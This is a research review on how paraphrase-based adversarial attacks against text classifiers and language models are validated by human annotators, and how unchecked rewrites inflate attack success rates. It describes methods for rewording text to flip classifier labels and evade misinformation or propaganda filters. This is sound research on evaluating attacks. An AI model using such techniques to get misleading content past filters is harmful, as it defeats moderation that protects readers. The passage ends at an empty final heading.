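# Human validation of paraphrase-based adversarial text and the inflation of attack success rates

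## What counts as a successful paraphrase attack?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as spam or not spam, abusive or harmless, favourable or unfavourable review. A paraphrase attack, used to test a classifier or get past it, rewords whole sentences of a correctly classified text in search of a version that the classifier sorts differently. If that version still belongs in the original category, the classifier has made an error, but if the rewording has moved the text into the new category, the classifier is correct. The attack success rate, the standard measure of these attacks, counts both outcomes as successes unless someone checks the rewrites, most directly by having people read them.

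Researchers often test attacks on movie reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a collection of review sentences labeled by human readers. Stanford CS224u, a university course that works with the collection, uses a scale from "very negative" through "neutral" to the positive grades. Many attack studies use a simpler version, SST-2, which labels every sentence either positive or negative. A text's gold label is the one its dataset records as correct.

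An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer hasn't changed. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) give one in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. Their program reworded "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", a negative verdict on a film, as "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The classifier under attack, called the victim classifier, labelled the original correctly but got the reordered version wrong. The two sentences have the same content apart from the change from "a child" to "the child", and no reader would take the second for praise.

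Suppose, as an invented example, that the program had dropped the negation and produced "in watching the child suffer, there is pleasure". This sentence is positive, so a classifier that changes its label from negative to positive is correct. Iyyer and colleagues warned that generated paraphrases can lose negations. Each rewrite that an attack produces is a candidate, and a candidate is a flip if the classifier labeled the original correctly but gives the candidate a different label. Both versions of the child sentence would be flips, but only the one that keeps the negation exposes an error.

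### How attacks produce their rewrites

The older method is to translate a sentence into another language and back. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) did this with English sentences, using Portuguese and French, in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. Nie (2019), in a reading-group post of the same title about that paper, explains the reasoning that two English strings with the same French translation probably mean the same thing. Nie also notes as a weakness that these rewrites tend to differ from the original only in a few places, whereas people asked to rephrase a sentence change more of it.

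Iyyer and colleagues built a program that takes a sentence and an outline of a target grammatical structure, such as one that opens with a prepositional phrase, and rewrites the sentence to fit that structure. Running it with ten different outlines gives ten candidates for each original. They also used back-translation, but to create the sentence pairs for training the program.

Since 2023, attackers have also simply prompted a language model to write the paraphrase. In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 an original sentence, its gold label and an instruction such as "Paraphrase the sentence" or "Change the syntactic structure of the sentence". The same model then served as the victim classifier. The prompt also required the new sentence to keep the original meaning but be classified under a different label. These two requirements are in tension,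 because the easiest way for a model to write a sentence that belongs under another label is to change the meaning.

Attacks also differ in how much the rewriter learns about its target. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), people and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote personal stories to fool a classifier that sorts true accounts from made-up ones, and they saw the classifier's answer and confidence after every attempt. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text or images, includes a blind attack in which a language model writes four independent paraphrases without seeing the correct answer or any response from the target.

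Some less common generators rewrite a text in another style, such as that of the Bible. *SPARTA* (2025) encodes a sentence as a list of numbers, searches nearby lists and decodes the results into sentences, though its target was a model that marks out objects in images on a written request, not a text classifier. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) observe in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that researchers have studied paraphrase attacks far less than attacks that swap single words or characters.

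### The attack success rate

Let D be a test set of texts x with gold labels y, and let f(x) be the label that the victim classifier gives to x. Let C be the part of D that the classifier gets right, so that f(x) = y for every pair in C. For each original x in C, the attack produces a set of candidates A(x). The attack success rate, or ASR, is

ASR = |{(x, y) ∈ C : f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ ∈ A(x)}| / |C|

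The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly labelled originals for which the attack finds at least one paraphrase that flips the classifier's label. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and the attack flips the label for 450 of those, the ASR is 50 percent. The 100 reviews that the classifier mislabelled are excluded because it got them wrong without an attack.

Studies use different denominators for the success rate. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), which ran a word-level attack, divides by the whole test set. This would lower the rate in the invented case above from 50 percent to 45, because it multiplies the rate by the classifier's accuracy. *PivotAttack* (2026), which also ran a word-level attack, leaves out inputs on which a language model refuses to answer. Pfründer and colleagues attacked only the stories that their classifier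 had labelled correctly with at least 80 percent confidence, 262 of the 505 in the test set, because a trivial change can flip a borderline case. Each choice has its reasons, but success rates with different denominators are not directly comparable.

The words "at least one" in the definition matter as much as the denominator. An attack that may try ten rewrites needs only one of them to work. If each rewrite had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a flip, ten rewrites would flip 65 percent of originals (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Rewrites of the same sentence resemble each other, so the real gain is usually smaller, but still large. Xu and colleagues tried nine instructions against GPT-3.5 on SST-2. Only two asked for a paraphrase or a new sentence structure; the rest changed characters or words, or added a meaningless handle to the end. No single instruction reached an ASR above 23 percent, and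 plain paraphrasing reached about 10 percent. When they counted an original as broken if any of the nine instructions produced a flip, the ASR was 56 percent.

Iyyer and colleagues used the same rule, so one wrong answer among the ten paraphrases was enough to "break" an example. When Kassem and Saad (2024) reran the program for *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, they found that neither the paper nor the code specified which of the ten to keep. They queried the victim classifier on all ten and kept the one that scored highest on confusing it and on a measure of whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly reports that a defence for search engines' ranking models looked much more effective against an attack with a small search budget than against the same attack with a larger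 one. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts behind it. More attempts also mean more chances that a rewrite has drifted from the original meaning, and the search stops at any rewrite that changes the answer.

When the victim is a language model, some flips would have happened without any rewriting, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. *DecisionRobust* measured this by sending identical requests again. The failure rate was lower than that of the combined attacks on every group of data, but it should still be reported alongside an ASR as a baseline.

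### The conditions a flip should meet

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the missing requirement into their definition. Their term for a fair adversarial example is a semantically equivalent adversary, or SEA:

SEA(x, x′) = 1 if SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′); otherwise 0

SemEq(x, x′) is 1 when the two texts are semantically equivalent, meaning they say the same thing, and 0 otherwise. Both halves of the formula must hold. The formula compares the classifier's two answers with each other, not with the gold label, but Ribeiro and colleagues ran their experiments only on originals the model had answered correctly, so a changed answer on an equivalent text had to be a mistake.

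SemEq is the translation system's probability of producing x′ from x, divided by its probability of reproducing x, with a ceiling of 1. The division is needed because when a sentence has many good paraphrases, the system spreads probability among them and each gets a low raw probability. A candidate counts as equivalent if the ratio reaches 0.0008, a threshold based on crowd workers' judgements of a sample of pairs.

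An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows that the validity of a paraphrase is a matter of degree. A model that answers questions about pictures answered "pink" when asked "What color is the tray?" Its answer changed to "green" when the question was reworded as "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" or "How color is tray?". Ribeiro and colleagues accept the first two rewordings as equivalent, consider the third close enough to be useful, and reject the fourth as ungrammatical.

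Nie reports the reading group's objection that linguists have no precise and objective definition of meaning, so nobody can say exactly when two sentences are equivalent. Two sentences may also serve a task equally well without being synonymous. In practice, "equivalent" came to mean whatever the crowd workers accepted. The condition still has some use, but the measurement depends partly on how the question to annotators is worded.

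*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) splits the requirement into four linguistic constraints and illustrates each with a damaged version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What must hold | A change that breaks it | Expected of paraphrase attacks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" | Yes |
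| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" | Yes |
| Overlap | Few characters differ from the original | "5umm3r's" for "summer's" | No |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect tampering | "Am I gonna compare thee" | Yes |

Requiring overlap with the original text makes sense for attacks that misspell words. A paraphrase may change nearly every word and still be fair, so Morris and colleagues do not expect overlap from paraphrases. Which of the other criteria apply depends on the situation. A plagiarist trying to evade a detector needs correct grammar. People who trade illegal copies of a document know that someone has altered the file and don't mind, as long as the content is preserved.

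Label preservation, the condition that the rewrite deserves the same task label as the original, is not among the four. Morris and colleagues treat it as a consequence of semantics, since the correct output normally stays the same if the meaning does. As an exception, they cite the task of telling modern English from Shakespearean English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. A study that claims a classifier erred must therefore require label preservation. Meaning preservation is a stricter condition in most tasks. Naturalness means that the text reads as if a competent writer wrote it, and it covers roughly what Morris and colleagues divide between grammaticality and non-suspicion. A flip is valid when it preserves the label and meets any other conditions the study has set.

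Morris and colleagues also wrote that paraphrases preserve semantics "by definition". That is true of the word "paraphrase", but a paraphrase program can output text with a different meaning, as the missing "no" shows.

### Where a check can enter

The ASR formula checks none of these conditions, only whether f(x′) ≠ y. An attack that replaced every negative review with "a wonderful film" and every positive one with "a dreadful film" would score close to 100 percent against any competent classifier without uncovering any errors. Tonni and colleagues likewise point out that an attacker can change a prediction by altering a text beyond recognition, and that researchers therefore need separate measures of quality.

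A validity check can be built into the attack itself. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks, mostly at word and character level, divides an attack into four parts: a goal function that tests whether the answer has changed, a set of constraints chosen by the designer, a method of altering the text and a method of search. For two of the library's word-level attacks, PWWS and PSO, the only constraint is a ban on replacing very common words such as "the", so whether the altered text keeps its meaning depends on the quality of the synonym lists. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, tightening the constraints on one word-level attack cut its success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

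Researchers can also make the success rate depend on the check. Xu and colleagues filter each candidate before it reaches the classifier. If a candidate fails, the filter replaces it with the original text, which the classifier already labels correctly, so the attempt counts as a failure. *DecisionRobust* reports both a raw ASR and a "label-consistent" ASR for inputs that retain their reference label, and warns that the raw figure alone can overstate how often an attack exposes errors. *PivotAttack* reports a similarity score alongside the ASR, but the score does not affect the ASR. Readers can see that the rewrites were similar to the originals on average, but not how many of the changed predictions came from valid paraphrases.

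Whether a check of this sort works depends on what it measures. For their word-level and character-level instructions, Xu and colleagues rejected candidates that changed more than 15 percent of the words. Deleting "no" from the nine-word child sentence changes 11 percent and would pass, while the faithful reordering would fail because it changes all nine words when compared with the original position by position. For sentence-level rewrites, they lifted the limit and relied on an automatic score of similarity in meaning.

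## Can a rewrite keep its label and still change its meaning?

A rewrite can keep its label and still move far from the original meaning, because a label carries much less information than a sentence. SST-2, for example, has only two labels for thousands of review sentences. A rewrite can also keep the content but need a different label, if the label depends on how the text is written. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) distinguishes meaning preservation, which is a relation between two texts, x and x′, from label preservation, which is a relation between their correct labels, y and y′.

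*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* reports a successful attack on a sentence that called a film's characters interesting and "often very creatively constructed from figure to backstory". The paraphrase said "they are often built from memory to backstory", which drops the praise for creativity and adds a reference to memory. It still calls the characters interesting, so most readers would label it positive, and the classifier's new label was wrong. The attack is therefore valid in a study that only requires paraphrases to keep their label, but not in one that requires them to keep their meaning.

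Iyyer and colleagues had people check both labels and paraphrase quality, but on different sentences. The workers who saw the adversarial examples only chose a task label, such as positive or negative. Other workers rated the quality of the program's paraphrases of sentences from a separate collection. We therefore can't tell from the two results how many adversarial examples kept both their label and their meaning.

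In propaganda detection, a rewrite can change the correct label while keeping the content. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers that includes propaganda detection as one of its four tasks. A sentence counts as propaganda, whether or not it is false, if its writer tries to influence readers by means other than an objective presentation of the facts, for example by appealing to emotion. One such sentence in the benchmark begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and then calls the Trump administration firm with Russia. If an attack changed "hysteria" to "objections", the sentence would make the same claim about Russia and still report that the left disagreed. But it would lose the emotive word that probably earned it the label, so a classifier would be right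 to answer "no propaganda".

Arguably, "hysteria" is part of the meaning, because it describes the objections as irrational. Whether the invented rewrite preserves meaning then depends on whether tone counts as meaning, and annotators need to know whether to count it.

In the attack that Przybyła and colleagues describe, BERT-ATTACK, a word-level method, tried 26 versions before it replaced "Despite" with "Given". The classifier's output went from 95 percent confidence that the text was propaganda to 55 percent confidence that it was not. They count this as a good adversarial example with a small change in meaning. The propaganda label still seems to fit, since "hysteria" is still there. But the meaning has changed more than a one-word edit suggests, because the text now presents the hysteria as a reason for the claim instead of an obstacle to it.

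In BODEGA's task on hyperpartisan (strongly one-sided) news, journalists rated whole sources for bias, and each article takes its source's rating. The classifier is given only the article, so it has to rely on style. If an attack rewrites a slanted article in neutral prose, the article still counts as hyperpartisan under the dataset's rule because its source is the same, but a reader would have no grounds for that label.

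### When the same meaning guarantees the same label

Meaning preservation implies label preservation under two assumptions. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) uses a labeling oracle, O, which gives the true label of any text. The first assumption is that the true label depends only on meaning, so O(x) = h(m(x)), where m(x) is the meaning of x and h is some function. The second is that the gold label y is correct, so y = O(x). If a rewrite x′ means the same as x, then m(x′) = m(x), so O(x′) = O(x) = y and the rewrite keeps its gold label. But a rewrite can also keep its label when its meaning changes, because h gives the same label to many different meanings.

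In propaganda and hyperpartisan news detection, the correct label can depend on wording as well as meaning. The gold label can also be wrong. Suppose a dataset labels a scathing review as positive, and a classifier trained on similar mistakes does the same. If a faithful paraphrase changes the classifier's answer to "negative", the change counts toward the attack success rate even though the new answer is correct.

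The argument also assumes that the rewrite means the same thing as the original, but attacks usually produce text that is only close in meaning. How much that matters depends on how finely the task's labels divide meanings. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*. TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, changed "Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede" to "Juniper's largest moon, Jupiter" in a news story. The new phrase makes no astronomical sense, but the task was to sort news by topic, and the story still belongs under science and technology. In fact-checking, the same edit would have changed the correct label from true to false.

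Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, a speaker says of a machine, "I'm going to have to do something sooner or later", which supports the second sentence, that it might need some work. CLARE, a word-level attack that uses a language model to propose changes, replaced "something" with "nothing". The second sentence no longer follows, so the classifier correctly stopped predicting "entailment". In fact-checking, changing a date or number, such as 1969 to 1968, can also reverse a claim's label while leaving nearly every word in place.

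A sentiment label more easily survives a change in meaning. Lei and colleagues' own attack, PLAT, turned "I love this place" into "I can't recommend Aptopia enough", which invents a name for the restaurant but is just as favourable. However, CLARE turned the same sentence into "I hate this place", which reverses the sentiment.

### Studies that measured both

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, asked people about meaning and label separately. Their attack trains a text generator against the victim classifier and afterwards works without access to it. The generator learns to reproduce its input with small changes. They also considered a paraphrase generator, but it did badly on their test material, Yelp reviews of at most 50 words and punctuation marks. They compared their method with two word-level attacks, TextFooler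 and HotFlip, so the results concern small edits rather than whole-sentence paraphrases.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues tuned all three attacks to lower the classifier's accuracy by similar amounts so that the comparison would be fair. At each of two attack strengths, they took 50 successful examples per method, half from positive reviews and half from negative ones. Crowd workers saw each altered review beside its original and said whether it was a good paraphrase, with "somewhat" as a middle option. They also judged, without being shown the original, how natural the altered review was and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell.

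TextFooler scored best on similarity and naturalness, but the generator scored best on label preservation. This is probably because word-level attacks target the words that matter most to the classifier, which in a review are often the words that carry the opinion. If an attack distorts one of them, the other forty words still match, and a reader may well call the result "somewhat" a paraphrase. With 50 examples, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points, so the ranking is less certain than the existence of a gap between the two questions.

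Successive versions of the generator give more direct evidence that a rewrite can resemble the original without keeping its label. Two annotators read a small sample from each version. In an early version, only 12 percent of outputs had the original sentiment, 8 percent had the opposite one, and the annotators could not tell the sentiment of the other 80 percent. Xu, Zhong and colleagues then set the generator to aim for less confident wrong answers, which raised the share that kept the original sentiment to 46 percent. Next they changed how the generator represents words. Standard numerical representations put "cheap" and "pricey" close together because the two words appear in similar contexts, and the replacement moves such opposites further apart. The share rose to 64 percent, while a standard measure of word overlap with the original stayed at about 80 out of 100.

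*Elephant in the Room* (2020), by the same four researchers, had already found that on short, clearly worded Yelp reviews, the six attacks it tested tended to reverse the sentiment of the text itself.

Lei and colleagues built PLAT with this problem in mind. It removes a phrase from the text and has a language model fill the gap, so its edits are larger than single words but smaller than full paraphrases. Many attacks discard candidates that a program scores as too dissimilar from the original. PLAT instead uses a language model adapted to each class and asks how probable the new phrase b is under each one:

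R = L(b | original class) / max L(b | any other class)

PLAT keeps a replacement phrase only if R is at least 1. In a positive review, for example, the new phrase must be at least as typical of positive reviews as of negative ones. A phrase can pass this test without meaning the same thing as the one it replaces.

For the human evaluation, 60 volunteers judged 100 successful attacks per method on Yelp reviews, with six responses for each example.

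| Attack | Kept the meaning | Kept the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PLAT | 39.8% | 77.1% |
| CLARE | 33.3% | 49.8% |

The gap for PLAT means that in at least 37 percent of the judgements, a rewrite changed the meaning of the text without changing its label. PLAT's advantage over CLARE is also much larger on label than on meaning, as one would expect from a filter that checks only the class. But Lei and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation without the filter, so other differences between the attacks may have contributed. They tested the filter indirectly, by training classifiers only on PLAT's outputs with the original labels attached. These classifiers reached 88.8 percent accuracy on real reviews, against 87.3 percent for classifiers trained on outputs made without the filter.

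The wording of the questions probably widened the gap. Volunteers judged meaning by whether the modified words "mean the same thing" as the words they replaced, which is a strict test. They judged the label by whether any modification reversed the sentiment of the part it changed, so a change from praise to something neutral would pass. A single reversed phrase would fail, even if the review as a whole stayed positive.

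In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped the requirement that a rewrite keep the original meaning. They had a language model rewrite factual claims using 23 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to authority and deliberate vagueness. These techniques change emphasis and framing, so a test for equal meaning would reject many rewrites that are just as true or false as the original. One false claim became "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" The rewrite scored only 0.45 on an automatic similarity measure but was still false.

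An annotator checked 690 of the rewrites, 30 for each technique, against the evidence for the original claim and judged each one "true", "false" or "not enough information". The annotator did not see the original claim, so its wording could not influence the verdict. Leite and colleagues then excluded the eight techniques that kept the label in 80 percent of cases or fewer. The worst of these, the appeal to fear, kept it in only 2 of 30. Among rewrites from the other fifteen techniques, 90.22 percent kept the label, 1.56 percent reversed it, and 8.22 percent could no longer be verified.

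The 90 percent figure covers only the techniques that passed and comes from the same sample used to select them, so new rewrites would probably do slightly worse. Of all 690 claims, about 73 percent kept their label. As with the early grey-box generator, most failures were texts that no longer had a clear label.

The attack was much stronger when rewrites could change the meaning. On FEVER, a collection of claims based on Wikipedia, a classifier given the right evidence labelled 94.3 percent of the original claims correctly. Its accuracy fell to 91.2 percent on neutral paraphrases and to 76.4 percent on persuasive rewrites that used a randomly chosen technique, both written by the same language model. If the original label was no longer correct for one persuasive rewrite in ten, those invalid rewrites could account for at most about 10 points of the 18-point drop from the original claims.

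Vagueness was the most effective technique for getting false claims past this classifier, with a success rate of 38 percent. One rewrite changed "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months". A change like this can make a false claim true, as it would here if the real figure were 45 days. The annotator found no such reversals among the 30 vague claims in the sample, though two were impossible to verify. This suggests that reversals are uncommon, but the sample is too small to rule them out.

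### Weighing input damage against output damage

Machine translation has no small set of labels to preserve, so researchers needed another way to decide when an attack is fair. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed that an attack should preserve the meaning of the input while destroying the meaning of the output. If the input's meaning were allowed to change, they point out, "he's very friendly" would count as a fair alteration of "he's very adversarial".

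Their criterion treats both kinds of change as matters of degree. Let s_src be the similarity between the original and altered input, from 0 to 1. Let s be the similarity between the system's translation of the original and a correct reference translation, and s′ the same for its translation of the altered input. The relative damage to the output is

d_tgt = (s − s′) / s, or 0 if the translation did not get worse

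and the attack succeeds if

s_src + d_tgt > 1

The condition is the same as d_tgt > 1 − s_src, so an attack succeeds only if the output loses a larger share of its meaning than the input does. If an edit leaves the input with a similarity of 0.8 to the original and halves the translation's score from 0.6 to 0.3, the sum is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and the attack succeeds. If an edit that lowers the similarity to 0.4 also halves the score, the sum is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and the attack fails.

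Michel and colleagues consider human judgement the best measure of similarity and wrote a six-level scale for it, running from "completely different" through "some key information is different" to equal meaning in well-formed language. For their main comparison, they used an automatic score based on shared sequences of characters. This score agreed with human ratings better than two common alternatives did, though the correlation on French sentences was only 0.59. They tested changes to at most three words, not paraphrases, and this score would penalise a faithful paraphrase for its new wording.

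The criterion changed which attack looked best. On one French-to-English system, unrestricted word replacement damaged the output most, scoring 0.256 against 0.236 for swapping letters within words. But the altered input's similarity to the original was only 0.743, against 0.866 for letter swaps. Damage and similarity add up to 0.999 for word replacement and 1.102 for letter swaps, so only the letter swaps passed. Michel's thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes later uses of the framework, including tests of programs that translate sentences into formal commands and an attack trained with these scores as its reward.

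Adding the two scores lets a large loss of meaning in the output offset a loss of meaning in the input, which may not be acceptable. An input that has lost 40 percent of its meaning still passes if the output has lost half. Michel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both scores and using the sum only when a single figure is necessary.

They also mention that the method could extend to classification with a different threshold. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so d_tgt is 1 whenever a correct answer becomes incorrect, and s_src + d_tgt exceeds 1 for any input with the slightest similarity to the original. Raising the threshold to 1.8 would require s_src to be above 0.8. For classifiers, the criterion therefore only sets a minimum similarity, and someone still has to establish that the changed answer is wrong.

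### Which property each use needs

A tester needs only the correct label of each rewrite to show that a classifier makes mistakes. In the notation above, the classifier errs whenever f(x′) ≠ O(x′), even if the rewrite changed the meaning. The "memory to backstory" sentence is therefore good evidence of an error. The label can even change, as long as someone supplies the new one. *Balanced Adversarial Training* calls examples "obstinate" when their true label has changed but the classifier's answer has not. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) reports that training against ordinary attacks can leave models vulnerable to obstinate examples. A classifier that learns to ignore changes of wording can also end up ignoring changes that alter the true label.

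To attribute a classifier's failure to sensitivity to phrasing, a tester needs rewrites that preserve the meaning as well as the label, so that only the phrasing differs from the original. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which measured how rewording benchmark questions affects language models, describes checks that the reworded questions keep their original meaning and still fit the intended answer.

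Someone trying to evade a filter wants to deliver a particular message, so preserving the label is not enough. Przybyła and colleagues imagine a foreign actor who wants to cause panic with a headline about radioactive dust "approaching" after a fire at a Ukrainian power plant. If a filter blocks it, changing "approaching" to "coming" delivers the same message. Replacing it with a false headline about a football result would keep the label "false" but not deliver the message. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) makes a similar point about authors who reword their abstracts to get better scores from a language model that reviews papers. These authors need to keep both the content and the formal style of the paper. An existing attack with no constraint on meaning produced moderately natural text, but human ratings showed that it lost the content.

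When the label depends on style, an evader may not need a rewrite to keep its label. Suppose a propagandist gets a claim past a filter by rewriting it in neutral language. If the claim was what mattered, the evasion succeeded, even though the filter classified the text correctly. This case would count as a success in a study of evasion but not as an error in a study of classifiers.

The rewrites in the deception experiment by Pfründer and colleagues should also be checked for meaning. Their prompt told the language models to maintain the meaning of the original statement. Whether a personal story is true depends on what happened to its author, so annotators cannot determine the correct label from the rewrite, but they can check whether it tells the same story as the original.

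A robustness guarantee means that the classifier will give the same answer for every text in some set around the original. Every text in the set must therefore deserve the original label, or a classifier that meets the guarantee will get the exceptions wrong. Nobody can check the labels of thousands of possible rewrites one by one, and defining the set as all texts with the right label would make the guarantee equivalent to perfect accuracy on that class. For a task where the label depends only on meaning, the practical choice is to define the set by closeness in meaning. The definition has to be strict, because a set built from standard word representations could contain both "cheap" and "pricey", and the classifier would have to treat them alike.

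## What did annotators find when they checked paraphrase attacks?

In 2018, crowd workers labelled paraphrases that had flipped a classifier's answer, and their labels matched the gold label 68 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the dataset and the attack. In two studies from 2026, raters judged language models' rewrites to be about as faithful as plain paraphrases or untouched originals. But the later studies sampled different kinds of rewrites and asked different questions, which may explain some of the apparent improvement.

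### Labels chosen by readers

The 2018 figures come from *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. Iyyer and colleagues compared their outline-based program, SCPN, with back-translation through Czech. They attacked classifiers on the positive-or-negative version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on SICK, a textual entailment dataset of short, simple sentence pairs. For SICK, they reworded only the first sentence of each pair.

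The researchers drew 100 adversarial examples at random for each generator. Three crowd workers chose a label for each example without seeing the original. The table gives the share of labels that matched the gold label.

| Attack | SST | SICK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCPN | 77.1% | 77.7% |
| Back-translation | 68.1% | 81.0% |

SST has only two labels, so a worker who disagreed with the gold label agreed with the classifier. Workers did this in about 23 percent of cases for SCPN and about 32 percent for back-translation.

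Iyyer and colleagues found SCPN's nine-point lead on SST encouraging, especially as SCPN also broke about twice as many SST examples as back-translation (41.8 percent against 20.2). But annotators checked at most 100 texts for each figure, so the nine-point lead could be chance, and back-translation did slightly better on SICK.

One of SCPN's successful attacks shows how a paraphrase can make a label doubtful without reversing it. The original review called a film "moody, heartbreaking" and praised a style that made the characters convincing "even when its script is not". The paraphrase drops both adjectives and the word "even". It is still mostly praise, but it has fewer clues to the reviewer's opinion, and some readers would probably hesitate over the label.

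Workers also disagree with gold labels on unaltered texts. Iyyer and colleagues didn't have workers label the original sentences, so the 23 percent includes both ordinary disagreement and disagreement caused by paraphrasing. If workers had rejected the gold label for, say, 8 percent of the originals, paraphrasing would account for only about 15 points.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) does include originals. Its attack works on whole documents, replacing some sentences with paraphrases and then, if the classifier still gives the right answer, replacing individual words. The attack cut one classifier's accuracy from 93.3 to 16.5 percent on real and fake news articles, from 99.7 to 31.1 percent on spam and legitimate emails, and from 96.4 to 30.0 percent on Yelp reviews.

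Five evaluators each labelled 60 shuffled texts, half of them originals and half rewrites, and the majority decided.

| Dataset | Originals labelled correctly | Rewrites labelled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News | 70% | 50% |
| Emails | 80% | 80% |
| Yelp | 100% | 100% |

The researchers concluded that the rewrites were faithful to the originals, but the sample is too small to support much confidence in that. The sixty texts were split across three datasets and two conditions, so each figure is based on about ten texts, and the drop on news amounts to two articles. Even ten correct answers out of ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as 70 percent.

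The news articles are a poor test in any case. The evaluators labeled only 70 percent of the originals correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, probably because readers often can't tell from the text alone whether a story is fake. If people can't label the original reliably, their labels are weak evidence of what the rewrite changed.

The Yelp reviews, by contrast, are too easy. The dataset contains only one-star and five-star reviews, and the attack could paraphrase at most a fifth of the sentences in each, so the remaining sentences would usually still show the reviewer's opinion. In SST, the paraphrased sentence is the entire text, and losing one word can make its label unclear.

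### Ratings of meaning

Iyyer and colleagues also checked the quality of their paraphrases before attacking any classifier. They took 100 pairs from a large collection of back-translated sentences, and three workers rated each paraphrase alongside its source sentence.

| Generator | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCPN, given a short outline | 62.3% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
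| SCPN, given a full sentence structure | 63.7% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Back-translation | 65.0% | 17.3% | 17.7% |

The differences between the systems are small. The results also exclude outputs that a program had already discarded for sharing too few words with the source or scoring too low on similarity.

SCPN's failures often came from forcing a sentence into an unsuitable structure. For example, one outline turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "look at the time the thief comes". Back-translation had a similar weakness when the researchers pushed it to produce more varied output, and workers rated 49 percent of those sentences as not paraphrases at all.

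Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know whether people or a program would find more adversaries with the same meaning as the original. They took 100 correctly answered examples from each of two tasks, answering questions about pictures and classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and compared three ways of attacking them:

- Three workers per example wrote their own rewrites. They had ten attempts, saw at once whether each one changed the model's answer, and then chose the successful rewrite closest to the original.
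- A program generated adversaries by back-translation and kept the one with the highest automatic similarity score.
- Workers chose the closest match from the program's five highest-scoring adversaries.

At least ten other workers then rated each adversary's similarity to the original from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning). For questions about a picture, they also saw the picture. An adversary counted as equivalent if its median rating was at least 4.

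The published results are counts of who succeeded in 300 comparisons per task. On the picture questions, for example, the program and the worker both succeeded in 54 comparisons and the program alone succeeded in another 54, so the program succeeded in 108 out of 300, or 36 percent. The same calculation for the other cases gives the following rates.

| Source of the adversary | Picture questions | Sentiment |
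| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by workers | 34% | 25% |
| Generated and chosen by the program | 36% | 26% |
| Generated by the program, chosen by workers | 45% | 33% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 77 percent for SCPN, because they are shares of all the originals attacked, not of the flips. The 64 percent of picture questions on which the program failed include those where it found no flip and those where raters rejected the flip. An attack would score 36 percent if it flipped 40 of 100 originals and raters rejected 4 of the flips, or if it flipped 90 and raters rejected 54.

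The rise from 36 to 45 percent shows that the automatic score often ranked a worse paraphrase first when an equivalent adversary was already among the top five. Workers were more reliable at spotting a good paraphrase than at writing one that fooled the model.

The workers' own rewrites also changed more of the text, differing from the originals by an average of 43 characters in the sentiment task, against 9 for the program's. The program typically made changes like "They are" to "They're", while one worker turned "Also great directing and photography" into "Photography and directing were on point". Another replaced "a huge disappointment" with a statement that the film "did not deliver what I hoped". Raters accepted this as equivalent although it is milder, so a rewrite can evidently get a median rating of 4 despite some change in strength.

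Ribeiro and colleagues also turned the program's adversaries into general search-and-replace rules, such as changing "What" to "Which" before a noun. They kept only rules that, according to the automatic score, preserved meaning at least 90 percent of the time. Then 26 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing judged 20 rules for each task. On average they accepted 17.3 of the sentiment rules but only 8.7 of the picture-question rules. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turns "What is on?" into "What is in?" A rule has to work in many sentences, so this is a harder test than judging one paraphrase.

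### Rewrites by language models

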